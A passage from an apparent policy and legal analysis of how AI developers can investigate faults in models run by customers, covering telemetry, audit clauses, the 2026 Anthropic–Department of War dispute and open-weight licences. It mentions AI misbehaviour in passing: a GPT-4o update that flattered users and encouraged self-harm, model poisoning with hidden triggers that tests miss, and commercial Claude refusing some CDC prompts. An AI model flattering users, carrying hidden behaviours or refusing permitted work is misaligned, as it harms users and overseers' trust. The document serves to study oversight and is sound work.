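If the fingerprint covers the weights, a match is strong evidence that the machine has loaded the developer's exact version. If it covers only the surrounding software, that software has to check the weights itself. Either way, the developer learns the version without seeing any client files, so this is probably the easiest telemetry for a bank to accept.

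But the bank fine-tuned its model, so the fingerprint will not match. A mismatch looks the same whether the bank changed one weight or all of them. The bank could register the fingerprint of its fine-tuned model when it first deploys it, so that later checks would show whether anyone had replaced the model. If the bank also kept the dated results and linked them to its conversation logs, it would have the kind of version record Dehghantanha and Homayoun want.

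Attestation also can't show that a model behaves well. The GPT-4o update that flattered its users was exactly what OpenAI had released, so it would have passed. Documents and client messages reach the model while it is running, and standing instructions may too, so a wrong entry in the document store could cause all the steering even if every check passed.

The protection that makes attestation trustworthy can also hinder an investigator. If the server's owner can't read the memory in which the model runs, even a cooperative bank may be unable to copy the weights.

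### Should telemetry be compulsory?

The best argument for compulsory telemetry is that some faults are too rare for any one customer to recognise. Suppose a fault in the base model affects one conversation in 10,000, and 100 customers each hold 10,000 conversations a month. Each customer would see about one strange answer a month and dismiss it. A developer that could examine all the conversations would have about 100 examples a month, enough to look for a pattern. Anthropic makes a similar argument for retention, although it concerns deliberate misuse. A customer that later wants to hide something would also find it harder to alter data that has already been collected.

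One drawback is weaker security. PTC's recommended set-up blocks network connections by default and keeps traffic between its software and the OpenAI model on private links. Compulsory telemetry would need an exception to rules like these, which an attacker could try to exploit. A developer that collected prompts from many banks would also become a very attractive target. A heartbeat carries much less information, but with Google's 30-minute limit, anyone who could cut the bank's internet connection for longer than that could shut down its adviser.

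Some customers can't have any outside connection. *Securing Intelligence* (Viggh and Tsagaratos, 2026), a report from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, argues for air-gapped AI partly on the ground that cloud models can expose sensitive information. A telemetry rule without exceptions would ban air-gapped systems, but exempting them would leave out some of the places where a fault could do the most damage, including classified networks.

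Customers may also leave. Bedrock's short-lived sharing rule led Securosis, a security research firm, to call AWS a mere "passthrough". A customer that objects can move to an open-weight model and turn off any telemetry in the serving software. The developer that insisted on telemetry would then see less than before, and the customers with the most sensitive data would probably leave first.

Compulsory prompt sharing therefore seems a poor choice for a bank. The bank could instead send the developer a version fingerprint and keep full logs on its own machines. This would preserve most of the evidence at much lower risk, although the developer would still need the bank's help to read the logs.

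In the bank example, the developer probably has a download record, a version number and perhaps a count of users. It could use these to work out which base model to test and which other customers have it. It would not know what the bank had used for fine-tuning, what the bank's documents said, or, until somebody complained, that any client had been steered. The developer has to ask the bank for this information, and the bank's duty to answer depends first on the contract it signed.

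## What can a contract make the customer do?

The developer would probably turn first to its audit right, a contract term that lets one party inspect the other's records or systems. Mistral AI has one in its terms for customers who run its models on their own machines. The table lists the parts of that right and shows how each would apply to the bank if it had signed those terms.

| Part | What the terms provide | Effect in the bank example |
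|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Mistral AI may check that the customer complies with the agreement | A fault that breaks no term gives no ground for an audit |
| Notice | Ten business days | Logs may expire in the meantime |
| Scope | Relevant documents, premises and computer systems | No mention of conversation logs or fine-tuned weights |
| Inspector | Mistral AI, or an auditor it chooses | The developer's own staff could come |
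| Confidentiality | Nothing in the audit clause | The bank must rely on the rest of its contract |
| Cost | Mistral AI pays, unless it finds a breach | The bank has a reason to hope nobody finds one |
| Remedy | Extra fees, or destruction of unauthorised copies, besides any other legal remedy | Neither would explain the fault |

Mistral AI may do this only once a year, so a second anomaly might have to wait.

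These limits make sense for a clause meant to catch customers who use more software than they pay for. NVIDIA (2026) licenses AI software that companies run themselves, and charges interest on any underpayment found in an audit. If the shortfall exceeds 5%, the customer also pays for the audit. The lawsuits are about money too. HealthEquity, a US health-savings company, and the software maker Quest disputed which agreement applied, how to count licences and what Quest could charge, according to The ITAM Review's *Another Quest audit ends up in court* (2024).

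Terms written for AI services more often let the customer check on the vendor, which doesn't help a developer that is worried about a customer's model. Mistral AI's *Data Processing Addendum*, for instance, requires the company to tell a customer if it can no longer meet its data-protection duties, and then lets the customer intervene.

A developer could try to use a licence audit to investigate a safety fault. Cohere's *Client License Agreement*, which applies to customers who buy through a reseller, forbids unlawful use of the models and lets Cohere audit compliance with the whole agreement. If the bank's steering might amount to illegal mis-selling, a developer with these terms could ask to inspect on that ground. But to find out whether its own model was at fault, the developer would have to accuse the bank of breaking the law, and the bank would probably respond through its lawyers.

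Vague wording is also risky. In *118 Data Resource v IDS Data Services*, an English case from 2014, a database owner had the right to send "any duly authorised representative" into its licensee's premises to inspect and audit, with no further detail. SCL's *Audit clauses in licences* recounts that 118 asked for almost unrestricted access to IDS's office, IT systems and documents. The companies were rivals, so the judge had to weigh 118's need to police the licence against IDS's need to protect its know-how, according to CMS Law-Now's *Access denied* (2015). Counsel's *118 Data Resource Ltd v IDS Data Services Ltd and others* explains that the court refused the order because 118 had not clearly shown that it could enter for the purposes it intended, or what it could do once inside. A developer that relied on a general right to "audit use" and asked to copy the bank's weights might well be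 refused too.

An audit right may also not clearly cover a model that the customer has fine-tuned. In *Café Indigo, LLC v. Pearl River Pastry, LLC* (2020), the US District Court for the District of New Hampshire considered a licence for vegan cake recipes. The baker had launched its own line of muffins, and the recipes' owner wanted to audit the records for those as well as for the licensed cakes. The judge thought the owner was likely to succeed on its audit right only "in limited fashion". A bank could similarly argue that its fine-tuned model is its own product, although a model built on the developer's weights is more obviously linked to the original than the muffins were to the licensed recipes.

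### What current licences require

Mistral AI's *Additional Terms* (2025) contain the broadest duty to help with a safety problem. The duty applies only to models that Mistral AI classifies as having "systemic risk", a category in the EU's AI Act for the most capable general-purpose models. A customer using one must report a serious incident to Mistral AI within 48 hours of learning about it. On request, the customer must also cooperate reasonably with safety measures and provide reasonable information relevant to systemic risks. Mistral AI may withdraw such a model if it reasonably decides that the risk has become unacceptable.

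These duties also apply when the model runs on the customer's own servers, but they might not cover the bank's case. The terms take their definitions from the AI Act, and one bank's poor savings advice may be neither a "serious incident" nor a "systemic risk". The developer could reply that it needs the bank's evidence to learn whether every copy has the fault. Even then, "reasonable information" might mean a summary rather than the logs.

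Security duties are more common. A customer must tell Mistral AI immediately if it suspects unauthorised access to the weights, and must take reasonable steps at its own expense to limit the damage. Google Cloud's air-gapped terms require customers to help with security breaches and list access logs among the measures a customer should have. Those logs record who accesses the software and models, but not the models' outputs.

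A permission to use data doesn't oblige the customer to send it. Cohere's agreement allows the company to collect and use what a customer enters into its models, including to check compliance, but doesn't require the customer to send Cohere the conversation logs from a private deployment. The customer must keep personal data away from Cohere unless it has signed a separate data-processing agreement. If the bank had these terms and no such agreement, it could not send unredacted logs even voluntarily.

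Customers have a better reason to report a fault when they want a free repair. NVIDIA requires a customer with a warranty claim to describe the problem within five business days of noticing it, but its performance warranty lasts only 30 days from delivery. Google Cloud's software warranty lasts a year but doesn't cover customers who modify the software. The bank noticed its problem after some months and had fine-tuned the model, so neither warranty would give it much incentive to report the problem.

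Resale lengthens the chain of contracts. Anthropic sells its own models on Bedrock, and AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* reproduces the terms. Customers must cooperate with Anthropic's reasonable requests for information to support compliance with its usage policy. AWS may also email a customer about suspected violations, and may suspend one that doesn't reply. Both powers are aimed at misuse, so a bank whose model malfunctioned without being misused could argue that they don't apply. AWS itself sells Alibaba's Qwen models, and the extra terms are each model's public licence.

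Mistral AI's *Partner-served deployment terms* (2026) cover sales through cloud providers and resellers. They allow audits only of customers who buy from a reseller and use their own machines. The table compares these terms with the others.

| Terms | Audit | Reports the customer must make | Updates | Copies after the licence ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral AI, customer's servers | Yearly, on 10 business days' notice | Leaked weights; serious incidents for systemic-risk models | Silent | Not covered in these terms |
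| Mistral AI, through a reseller | Yearly, on 30 business days' notice, by an outside auditor | The same | Silent | Destroy within 7 days, including customised models |
| Cohere, through a reseller | On 10 days' notice | Usage only | Optional, but support may stop after two missed updates | Delete within 5 days |
| Google Cloud, air-gapped | Left to the main agreement | Unauthorised access; loss or alteration of models | Within 30 days of notice, unless Google operates the system | Delete; no period given |
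| NVIDIA | Yearly; no notice period | Account security incidents and unauthorised use | Optional | Destroy promptly |
| Anthropic's models on AWS's Bedrock | None; must answer reasonable questions about use | Compromised accounts | Not needed; AWS runs the model | No copy to delete |

None of these terms expressly requires the customer to keep conversation logs. NVIDIA's come closest, requiring customers to keep "complete and accurate information" about their activities under the agreement until three years after it ends. Because the clause is about underpayments, this more naturally means records of licences and use, though a developer might argue that it includes logs. None of the terms mentions handing over fine-tuned weights for an investigation either. Order forms and negotiated contracts may require more, but they are rarely public.

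A duty to install updates is useful once the developer knows what to repair, but before that an update could overwrite the evidence.

### What happens if the customer refuses

If the bank has clearly promised to help and still refuses, the developer could sue for damages. But it would have to show what the refusal cost it, and it is hard to value logs that nobody has seen. Many contracts also cap damages. NVIDIA's licence limits most claims to the previous 12 months' fees and excludes lost profits. The exceptions include misuse of the software and breaches of confidentiality, but not refusing an audit. A customer paying $400,000 a year would therefore risk about that much, and a bank might willingly pay it to keep its records private. The developer can't solve this by writing a very large fixed sum into the contract, because courts generally refuse to award agreed damages that amount to a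 penalty, as the law firm Hunton points out.

Ending the licence is a stronger threat. A bank that has built its advice service around a model may prefer sharing some logs to replacing the model in a hurry. But termination only ends the bank's right to use the model, so a bank that ignored it would still have a working model. The developer may also lose the evidence if the bank complies, as under Google Cloud's terms. Under Mistral AI's reseller terms, the bank would have to destroy even its customised model within a week and certify that it had done so. Mistral AI could still audit for a year afterwards, but by then an auditor could check little more than whether the bank had deleted everything.

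The developer could instead ask a court for an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it. When asked for an injunction before trial, American courts consider whether the claimant is likely to win, whether it would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, which side would suffer more from the decision, and the public interest. Irreparable harm is the main obstacle. In the recipe case, the baker had agreed in its contract that any breach would cause irreparable harm and entitle the owner to an injunction. The US District Court for the District of New Hampshire still found no such harm and refused to order the audit.

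In *Master Tax LLC v. Ultimate Software Group, Inc* (2019), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, cancelled a lower court's early audit order. Ultimate had stopped using the software, and a separate order already protected the relevant materials, so Master Tax could wait and ask for a permanent order at the end of the case. The bank could therefore weaken the developer's case for urgent access by preserving its evidence. A developer might do better than these companies if it could show that the same fault was harming other customers' clients in the meantime, since a later audit could not undo that harm. It should probably still ask for the evidence to be preserved first.

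At the end of the case, a court may order the customer to perform its promise, a remedy called specific performance. *118 Data Resource* shows that the promise must be precise enough to enforce. Getting such an order also takes time. Anthropic's terms on Bedrock, for example, call for 45 days of informal talks before either side can start arbitration, although they let either side seek urgent orders.

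These terms do not bind people who did not sign them. The bank's clients have not agreed to let the developer read their conversations. If an outside company stores the logs or prepared the fine-tuning data, the developer generally has no contract with that company either. The developer can require the bank to obtain matching promises. NVIDIA similarly requires its customers to sign terms with their own end users that protect NVIDIA at least as well, and to help enforce them. But if a supplier refused, the developer would normally have a claim only against the bank. Someone who downloaded open weights has agreed at most to a public licence.

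### A clause written for incidents

A workable clause would be triggered by a fault instead of a suspected breach, and would have the developer request the least intrusive evidence first. The following plain-language illustration is not from a real contract and is not a substitute for legal drafting.

1. The customer keeps its conversation logs, settings and model versions for at least 180 days, on its own machines.
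2. Either side may open an investigation by describing, in writing, unexpected behaviour that could harm people or occur in other customers' copies. It does not have to allege a breach.
3. Within one working day, the customer stops deleting relevant records, copies the model, documents and settings, and sends the developer a hash of each file.
4. Within three working days, the customer answers questions about the model's version, its fine-tuning and recent changes. Within five, it runs the developer's tests on its own machines and reports the results.
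5. If the cause is still unknown, named investigators may read redacted logs at the customer's premises. They may examine the fine-tuned weights there only if an independent expert, whom both sides chose when they signed, agrees that nothing less will do.
6. The developer uses what it learns only to find and repair the fault and to warn others. It may not train on the evidence, charge fees because of it or show it to sales staff. If the base model is at fault, it must promptly tell every customer it can reach.
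7. The customer may withhold what the law forbids it to disclose, but must name the law and offer the closest lawful substitute.
8. Each side pays its own costs, whatever the cause.
9. The expert decides disputes about access within five working days, and either side may ask a court to enforce the decision.
10. If the licence ends, the customer stops using the model but keeps a sealed copy until the investigation closes.
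11. The customer obtains matching promises from suppliers that hold its logs or run its machines.

Mistral AI's audit clause makes a customer in breach pay for the audit. That is fair when the audit concerns unpaid fees, but in a safety investigation it would give the customer a reason to obstruct the search for the cause of the fault.

Suppose the bank has signed the illustrative clause, and the developer opens an investigation on Wednesday 10 June. By Thursday the bank has preserved everything, including logs from before the steering began in March. By Monday 15 June it has told the developer that it last fine-tuned the model in early March. By Wednesday 17 June it has replayed 50 of the bad conversations through the fine-tuned model and the base model, with the same documents and settings. The fine-tuned model steers the client in 41 and the base model in none.

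The developer now has good evidence that the fine-tuning is responsible, and it hasn't seen any client's name. Fifty clean replays can't rule out a fault that appears in fewer than about 6% of such conversations, so the developer might ask for a few hundred more before deciding not to warn other customers. If the base model had steered clients too, the developer would have had good reason to ask for the redacted logs, and the bank would have found it harder to object.

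Under a clause requiring 30 business days' notice, the auditor would not arrive until 22 July. If the bank kept logs for only 30 days, it would by then have deleted every conversation from before the notice.

The illustrative clause still depends on the bank running the tests honestly. The bank could test a different model or choose harmless conversations. The hashes and the expert make this riskier for the bank, but they can't rule it out.

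### Why a customer might refuse to sign

A bank may object that an investigation would expose its trade secrets. To reduce that risk, the clause starts with tests that the bank runs itself and limits who can see anything beyond the results. Mistral AI already accepts a similar limit in its reseller terms, which require an outside auditor with no competing interests and a professional duty of confidentiality. However, an investigator who has read the bank's sales methods can't forget them, so access to the weights should remain a last resort.

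Regulated data is a harder objection, because a contract between the bank and the developer can't waive a client's legal rights. The two can sign a data-processing agreement in advance, agree on what the bank will redact, and let the bank do the searching. Slides from the Idaho State Bar (2020) describe a customer that faced an audit of its TIBCO software by the accounting firm KPMG. For security reasons, the customer refused to run KPMG's automated scripts and instead searched with its own tools, using KPMG's list of keywords. It also used a confidentiality agreement to negotiate the scope, and attached its data security policies. The bank could likewise search its own logs and give the developer counts and redacted examples, but the developer would have to trust the search.

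Some customers will suspect, with reason, that "safety" is a pretext for a commercial audit. HealthEquity alleges that after a 2019 audit its subsidiary WageWorks bought a large number of Quest licences instead of fighting, then asked Quest how to track its use and followed the advice. Mondaq's *Audit Customer Sues Quest Alleging Predatory Audit Tactics* describes how it still ended up in another licensing dispute. In 2021 a New York court granted SEI Global Services an injunction against its supplier Advent Software, which had withheld the codes for software that SEI had licensed for over ten years. Advent cited breaches of contract, but the judge thought this looked like a pretext after SEI had refused to negotiate.

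The contract can address this by barring the developer from charging for anything its investigators find and by keeping its sales staff away from the investigators. Developers may object to having to ignore unpaid use they have seen, but they could still run an ordinary licence audit later, with the usual notice and separate evidence. The bank would also benefit from signing, because the developer would have to tell it about any fault in the base model found by another customer's investigation.

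## What happens when the customer is a government?

A government can refuse a developer access more firmly than a bank can, and it can punish a developer it distrusts. In 2026 the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) had a dispute with Anthropic over what the military could use Claude for. Nobody alleged that the model had malfunctioned, but the dispute went to court, and the filings describe in unusual detail what a developer can't see or do once its model is on a classified network.

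### How the dispute unfolded

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The defence software company Palantir hosted it inside secure military networks, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers. Anthropic's terms for Claude Gov allowed some uses forbidden to ordinary customers, including offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

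In fall 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), argued in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that today's models are not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons and that surveillance law has not caught up with what AI can do.

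| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 January | Secretary of War Pete Hegseth orders "any lawful use" language in all the department's AI contracts |
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree |
| 26 February | Amodei refuses |
| 27 February | President Trump tells every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology; Hegseth announces that Anthropic is a "supply chain risk" |
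| 3–5 March | Hegseth signs the formal designation, Anthropic receives notice of it, and the department orders Claude removed within 180 days |
| 9 March | Anthropic sues in California and in Washington |
| 26 March | The California court blocks the measures for the time being |
| 8 April | The Washington court declines to do the same |
| 19 May | The Washington court hears argument |
| 27 August | The California court rules for Anthropic on nearly every claim |
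| 25 September | The Washington court rules for the government, 2–1 |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the Washington court to rehear the case |

Anthropic had to sue twice because the department relied on two laws. Section 3252, a 2010 law, lets the Secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems, and Anthropic challenged its use in the federal court for the Northern District of California. The other law was the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Only the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., can review exclusions under that act, so Anthropic filed its second suit there.

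The interim rulings were split, and the D.C. Circuit's April decision meant that defence contractors still couldn't use Anthropic's models on defence contracts, MeriTalk reported. The judges had weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military purchasing during a conflict. At the May hearing, Anthropic's lawyer argued that if Claude didn't meet the government's needs, the government could simply not buy it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

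The final rulings also split. Section 3252 concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. In the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin held that this covers hidden attacks, not an open disagreement about contract terms. She also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticising it and had denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand.

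The 2018 law's broader definition covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. The D.C. Circuit majority decided that this requires no bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's reading of the narrower law, but disagreed with her about why the department had excluded Anthropic. It found that the reason was Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not its opinions.

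The two sides have announced no settlement, and Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the Washington case as ongoing in November. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's rehearing petition argues the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicts that the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now the designation under the 2018 law stands, while Judge Lin has set aside the other one.

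### What Anthropic could not do after deployment

Most of the evidence about access comes from sworn declarations by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, and the company's chief science officer. The last column of the table shows what that evidence would mean for a hypothetical fault.

| Could Anthropic do this on the department's systems? | Answer in the court record | Effect if the model developed a fault |
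|---|---|---|
| See what people asked Claude | No | It would learn of the fault only if someone told it |
| Read the safety monitor | No; Claude Gov scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't see the scores | It would miss even a sharp rise in risky prompts |
| Enter the running system | No | It could not collect logs, settings or documents |
| Alter the model | No | It could not repair the fault in place |
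| Shut the model down | No | It could not stop the harm |
| Enforce its usage limits technically | No; they exist only in the contract | It might never know of a breach |

Anthropic has more control over its commercial model than over Claude Gov. Safeguards on the commercial model can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene, while the monitor on Claude Gov only records activity.

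Updates don't give Anthropic access either. A deployed Claude model doesn't learn from use or change over time. To improve it, Anthropic must train a new model to replace it. The department and outside cloud companies then test the replacement before anyone may use it. They give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with those of earlier models and of people. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests, and only responds to the department's feedback and requests.

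This also makes repairs slow. If Anthropic found a fault in its base model through another customer, it could warn the department and offer a new model, but the department would decide when to install it. Swapping models is simple, according to a source close to Palantir who spoke to Scientific American, but getting approval is harder. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, said that even installing Microsoft Office on the department's systems "takes months and months and months".

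### The government's argument about vendor influence

Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating with Anthropic, also wrote the four-page memorandum behind the designation. He argued that AI models are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation", and that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if it thought the department had crossed one of its red lines. The department would then, he argued, be relying on "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He considered even the written usage limits an "operational veto". He later said that Anthropic's leaders had told the department in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception.

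The technical part of this argument changed during the case. On 17 March Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk in model updates. By the summer, government lawyers were saying that real-time access "is not DoW's true concern". They now feared "model poisoning", meaning that Anthropic might train a hidden behaviour into a future version.

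The court record strongly supports Anthropic's claim that it cannot access deployed models. The evidence came from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the outcome, but the department runs the networks and had good reason to contradict it, yet offered no evidence that Anthropic could reach a deployed model. The department also conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. It had audited its existing Anthropic software for malicious or unintended intrusions and did not claim to have found any. Judge Lin concluded that the department had misunderstood how the technology worked, and that Anthropic could easily have corrected the mistake if the department had asked before acting.

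The poisoning argument is harder to dismiss. Tests based on realistic tasks would miss a hidden trigger, like the name in Clarke and colleagues' experiment, unless the tests happened to include it. Judge Lin noted that the government had offered no evidence that its own tests were inadequate. That was a good answer to the legal claim, but it doesn't prove the tests would find a well-hidden behaviour. Still, the danger is the same with any developer's model, and the government could give no specific reason to think Anthropic would poison its own.

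When Anthropic said it had no "back door or remote 'kill switch'", the D.C. Circuit majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour through the training of each new version. The majority added that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The department could keep an old version indefinitely, but then it would fall behind.

That reasoning could discourage developers from building safety controls into a government's copy of a model. The majority took "manipulate" to mean roughly "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by CCIA, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court. A heartbeat like the one on Google's on-premise server, or a right like Mistral AI's to withdraw a dangerous model, might well meet that definition even if the vendor only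 meant to protect people. Judge Henderson, who dissented, thought the law covered only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

### Why the same separation prevents an investigation

To reassure the department, Anthropic had to show that it could not see, enter, change or stop the deployed model. The lack of access that makes this assurance convincing also hinders a developer investigating a fault, who would want at least to see what the model had done.

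Suppose Claude Gov summarises intelligence reports and leaves out a warning in one summary out of 2,000. A test with 1,000 prompts would have about a 61% chance of missing this fault. If analysts asked for 200,000 summaries a year, about 100 would lack a warning. An analyst would notice only by checking the original report, and Anthropic would have no way to notice.

This case would be easier than the bank's in one respect, because Anthropic trained Claude Gov itself and should still have an identical copy, along with the training records. Because the deployed model's weights don't change, a fault that appeared halfway through the year would probably come from new documents, changed settings or a new kind of request. Anthropic would need the prompts and documents to find out which, but those would be classified. The department could instead write an unclassified prompt that produced the same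 omission and let Anthropic study it on its own copy. This would work only if the fault still occurred with the rewritten prompt.

Anthropic had based its usage limits partly on what it knew about its models' weaknesses. Amodei told the department in January that the limits came from understanding "their capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". On classified networks, the developer can't learn about new failures unless the department reports them. The developer's advice about what the model can safely do would therefore become less reliable in the settings where the department most wanted to decide for itself.

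A developer can still ask questions, but the dispute shows that this can be risky too. Part of Michael's case was that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and press reports in the court record connected the question with the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to the Northern District of California, the government's record doesn't show whether the executive was worried about the ethics of the operation or about Claude's ability to do the task. Amodei had told the department that Anthropic had no objection. A developer that suspected a fault would have to ask much the same question, and the government may treat that question as evidence of disloyalty.

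An earlier problem at a civilian agency had gone better. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. When Anthropic heard about the refusals, it worked with the agency and outside partners to make a suitable model available. Nothing in the record suggests the agency was unhappy with the result, but government lawyers repeatedly cited the incident in 2026 as a reason to distrust Anthropic.

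### Who investigates instead

That leaves the department to investigate, with help from the contractor that hosts the model. They can read the prompts, and they know what the model was supposed to do. The department already has testers who compare each new model with earlier ones, and these testers could rerun a failed task on several models. They could also change the task's documents or settings one at a time, as the bank could. But they don't have the training records, so they could find out that the fault was in the model without learning how it got there or whether the next version would have it too.

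Analysts who use the model every day are the most likely to notice a fault. According to Scientific American, each model has its own characteristic errors, which analysts learn by trial and error. After a switch from Claude, they may keep checking for its mistakes while the replacement makes different ones. Kahn saw a slightly higher risk early on that they would rely too much on the machine. Removing a distrusted model also wastes what analysts have learned about its errors. Unless the department keeps a copy of the model with its logs, nobody can later investigate an old fault.

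Federal contract rules mostly require the vendor to give information to the government. Under the standard cyber-incident clause in the Defense Department's purchasing rules, the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement, a contractor that discovers a cyber incident affecting protected defence information must report it within 72 hours. It must also preserve images of the affected systems for at least 90 days and, on request, give the department access for forensic analysis. A model developer would like similar help from its customers, but this clause puts the duty on the vendor. The clause also concerns compromised networks and data, so a model that wrote bad summaries on a secure system would not normally trigger it.

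Rules on data use protect the government in a similar way. In an April 2025 memorandum, the White House budget office told agencies to bar vendors from training commercially available AI on non-public government data without the agency's explicit consent. The memorandum doesn't apply to national security systems, where classification rules restrict the data much more tightly.

Hegseth's "any lawful use" requirement may weaken a developer's position further. If the agreement permits every lawful use, there is much less for an ordinary audit to check, and the developer would have little ground for asking to see how the military used its model. A separate clause could still require the department to report faults and preserve logs. The department might accept this more readily than a usage limit, since it would not restrict operations.

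### Secrecy and immunity

If the department refused to help, the developer would struggle to get a court to compel it. Under sovereign immunity, nobody can sue the US government without its consent. Congress has consented to some suits, including the kind Anthropic brought in California, in which a company asks a court to set aside an unlawful agency decision. But such a suit would help only if the refusal broke a law, and a department can usually withhold its logs lawfully.

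A contractor can also sue the government for breach of contract. Such claims normally go to the Court of Federal Claims, which generally awards money rather than ordering the government to keep its promises. The developer may not have a contract with the government that covers the model. Anthropic signed an agreement directly with the department in July 2025, worth up to $200 million, but Claude Gov reached the department through partners' platforms. A developer in that position might have a claim only against the partner, which could not release classified records without the government's permission. If the developer sued the partner and asked the department for evidence, the department's rules would require its employees to get official approval before providing any.

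Even when a suit can go ahead, the government may invoke the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security. The leading case, *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), arose from the 1948 crash of an Air Force bomber that was testing secret electronic equipment. The widows of three civilians killed on board sued and asked for the official accident report. The Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold it and held that even the judge did not need to read it, because there was a reasonable danger that it would reveal military secrets. Relatives obtained the declassified report about half a century later and said it described maintenance failures and revealed nothing important about the equipment.

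A developer asking for logs of a military AI system would face the same argument, and the logs might really contain secrets. In April the D.C. Circuit was reluctant to interfere with the department's choice of AI suppliers, which suggests that judges would not be eager to order access. European developers could not rely on the EU's AI Act either, because it does not cover systems used only for military purposes.

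The government can still choose to share some of the evidence. In *Reynolds* it offered to let the widows' lawyers question the three surviving crew members, though not about classified matters. The Department of War could let a developer's staff question the analysts who had seen a fault, or let cleared staff read the logs on site. Anthropic had passed an 18-month vetting process and held a Top Secret facility clearance, but a clearance only makes a company eligible to see secrets, and the department decides which ones the company needs to know.

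## What can be done once the weights are public?

Anthropic at least knew that the Department of War was running Claude. The developer of an open-weight model often doesn't know who is running it, and it can't undo a release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI models. After outside testers found that the flattering GPT-4o update also encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version on its service. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month.

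Even with that figure, OpenAI can't tell how many organisations hold the model. One company's machines may download the file every time they restart, while another company may download it once and copy it to a thousand servers.

People who hold copies of the model can also fine-tune it, merge it with another model, switch off any safety filter that came with it, rename it and publish the result. Casper and colleagues point out that a model may be modified many times in this way, often in several countries, and that anyone who modifies it can introduce a harmful behaviour. If a bank downloads the fourth version, that version may have a fault that the original developer can't find in its own copy.

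### What public licences require

A public licence is usually the only agreement between the developer and the people who use an open-weight model. The table compares four such licences, starting with the most permissive.

| Licence | Reporting faults | Updates | Limits on use | Termination | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 (gpt-oss, many of Alibaba's Qwen models) | No duty | No duty | None, but anyone passing the model on must keep the legal notices | Only the patent permission, if the user sues over patents | Copyright owner, over missing notices |
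| Modified MIT (Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5) | No duty | No duty | Products with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must display the model's name | No clause | Moonshot AI, over a missing name or notice |
| Llama 4 Community License (Meta) | Invited | No duty | List of banned uses; the very largest companies need a separate licence | Meta may end it for a breach, and the user must then delete the model | Meta |
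| Gemma Terms of Use (Google's Gemma 3) | No duty | Google may issue them | List of banned uses, which users must pass on to anyone they give the model to | Google may end them for a breach, and the user must then delete the model and anything built from it | Google; a user who passes the model on, against the recipient |

None of these licences gives the developer a right to see logs or fine-tuned weights, so even perfect enforcement would not provide the evidence needed to investigate a fault. Meta's and Google's strongest remedy is to end the licence, which could force a customer to delete that evidence.

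Some licences include terms that are hard for the developer to enforce or check. Google reserves the right to restrict use of Gemma "remotely or otherwise", but it has no technical means of reaching a copy on a bank's own server. The CreativeML OpenRAIL-M licence, used for the 2022 release of the image generator Stable Diffusion, requires users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version, but the developer would not normally know whether they did.

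It is also unclear how firmly a licence binds someone who never accepted it. Meta asks people who download Llama from its official page on Hugging Face to accept the terms and give their contact details. Someone who gets the file from a colleague hasn't accepted those terms, so Meta might have to rely on copyright. But it is unsettled whether copyright protects weights, because they come from a training process rather than a human author. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that Chinese military users allegedly adopted Llama models even though Meta's licence explicitly banned this. A saver who gets bad advice generally couldn't enforce the licence either, because they are not a party to it.

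### Who can still act

The developer can still test its own copy of the base model, publish a warning and release a corrected version. The site that hosts the files can remove them or put a notice on the download page. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* accepts that nobody can roll back an open release, but argues that stopping downloads slows the model's spread and that a safer replacement can make the old model obsolete sooner.

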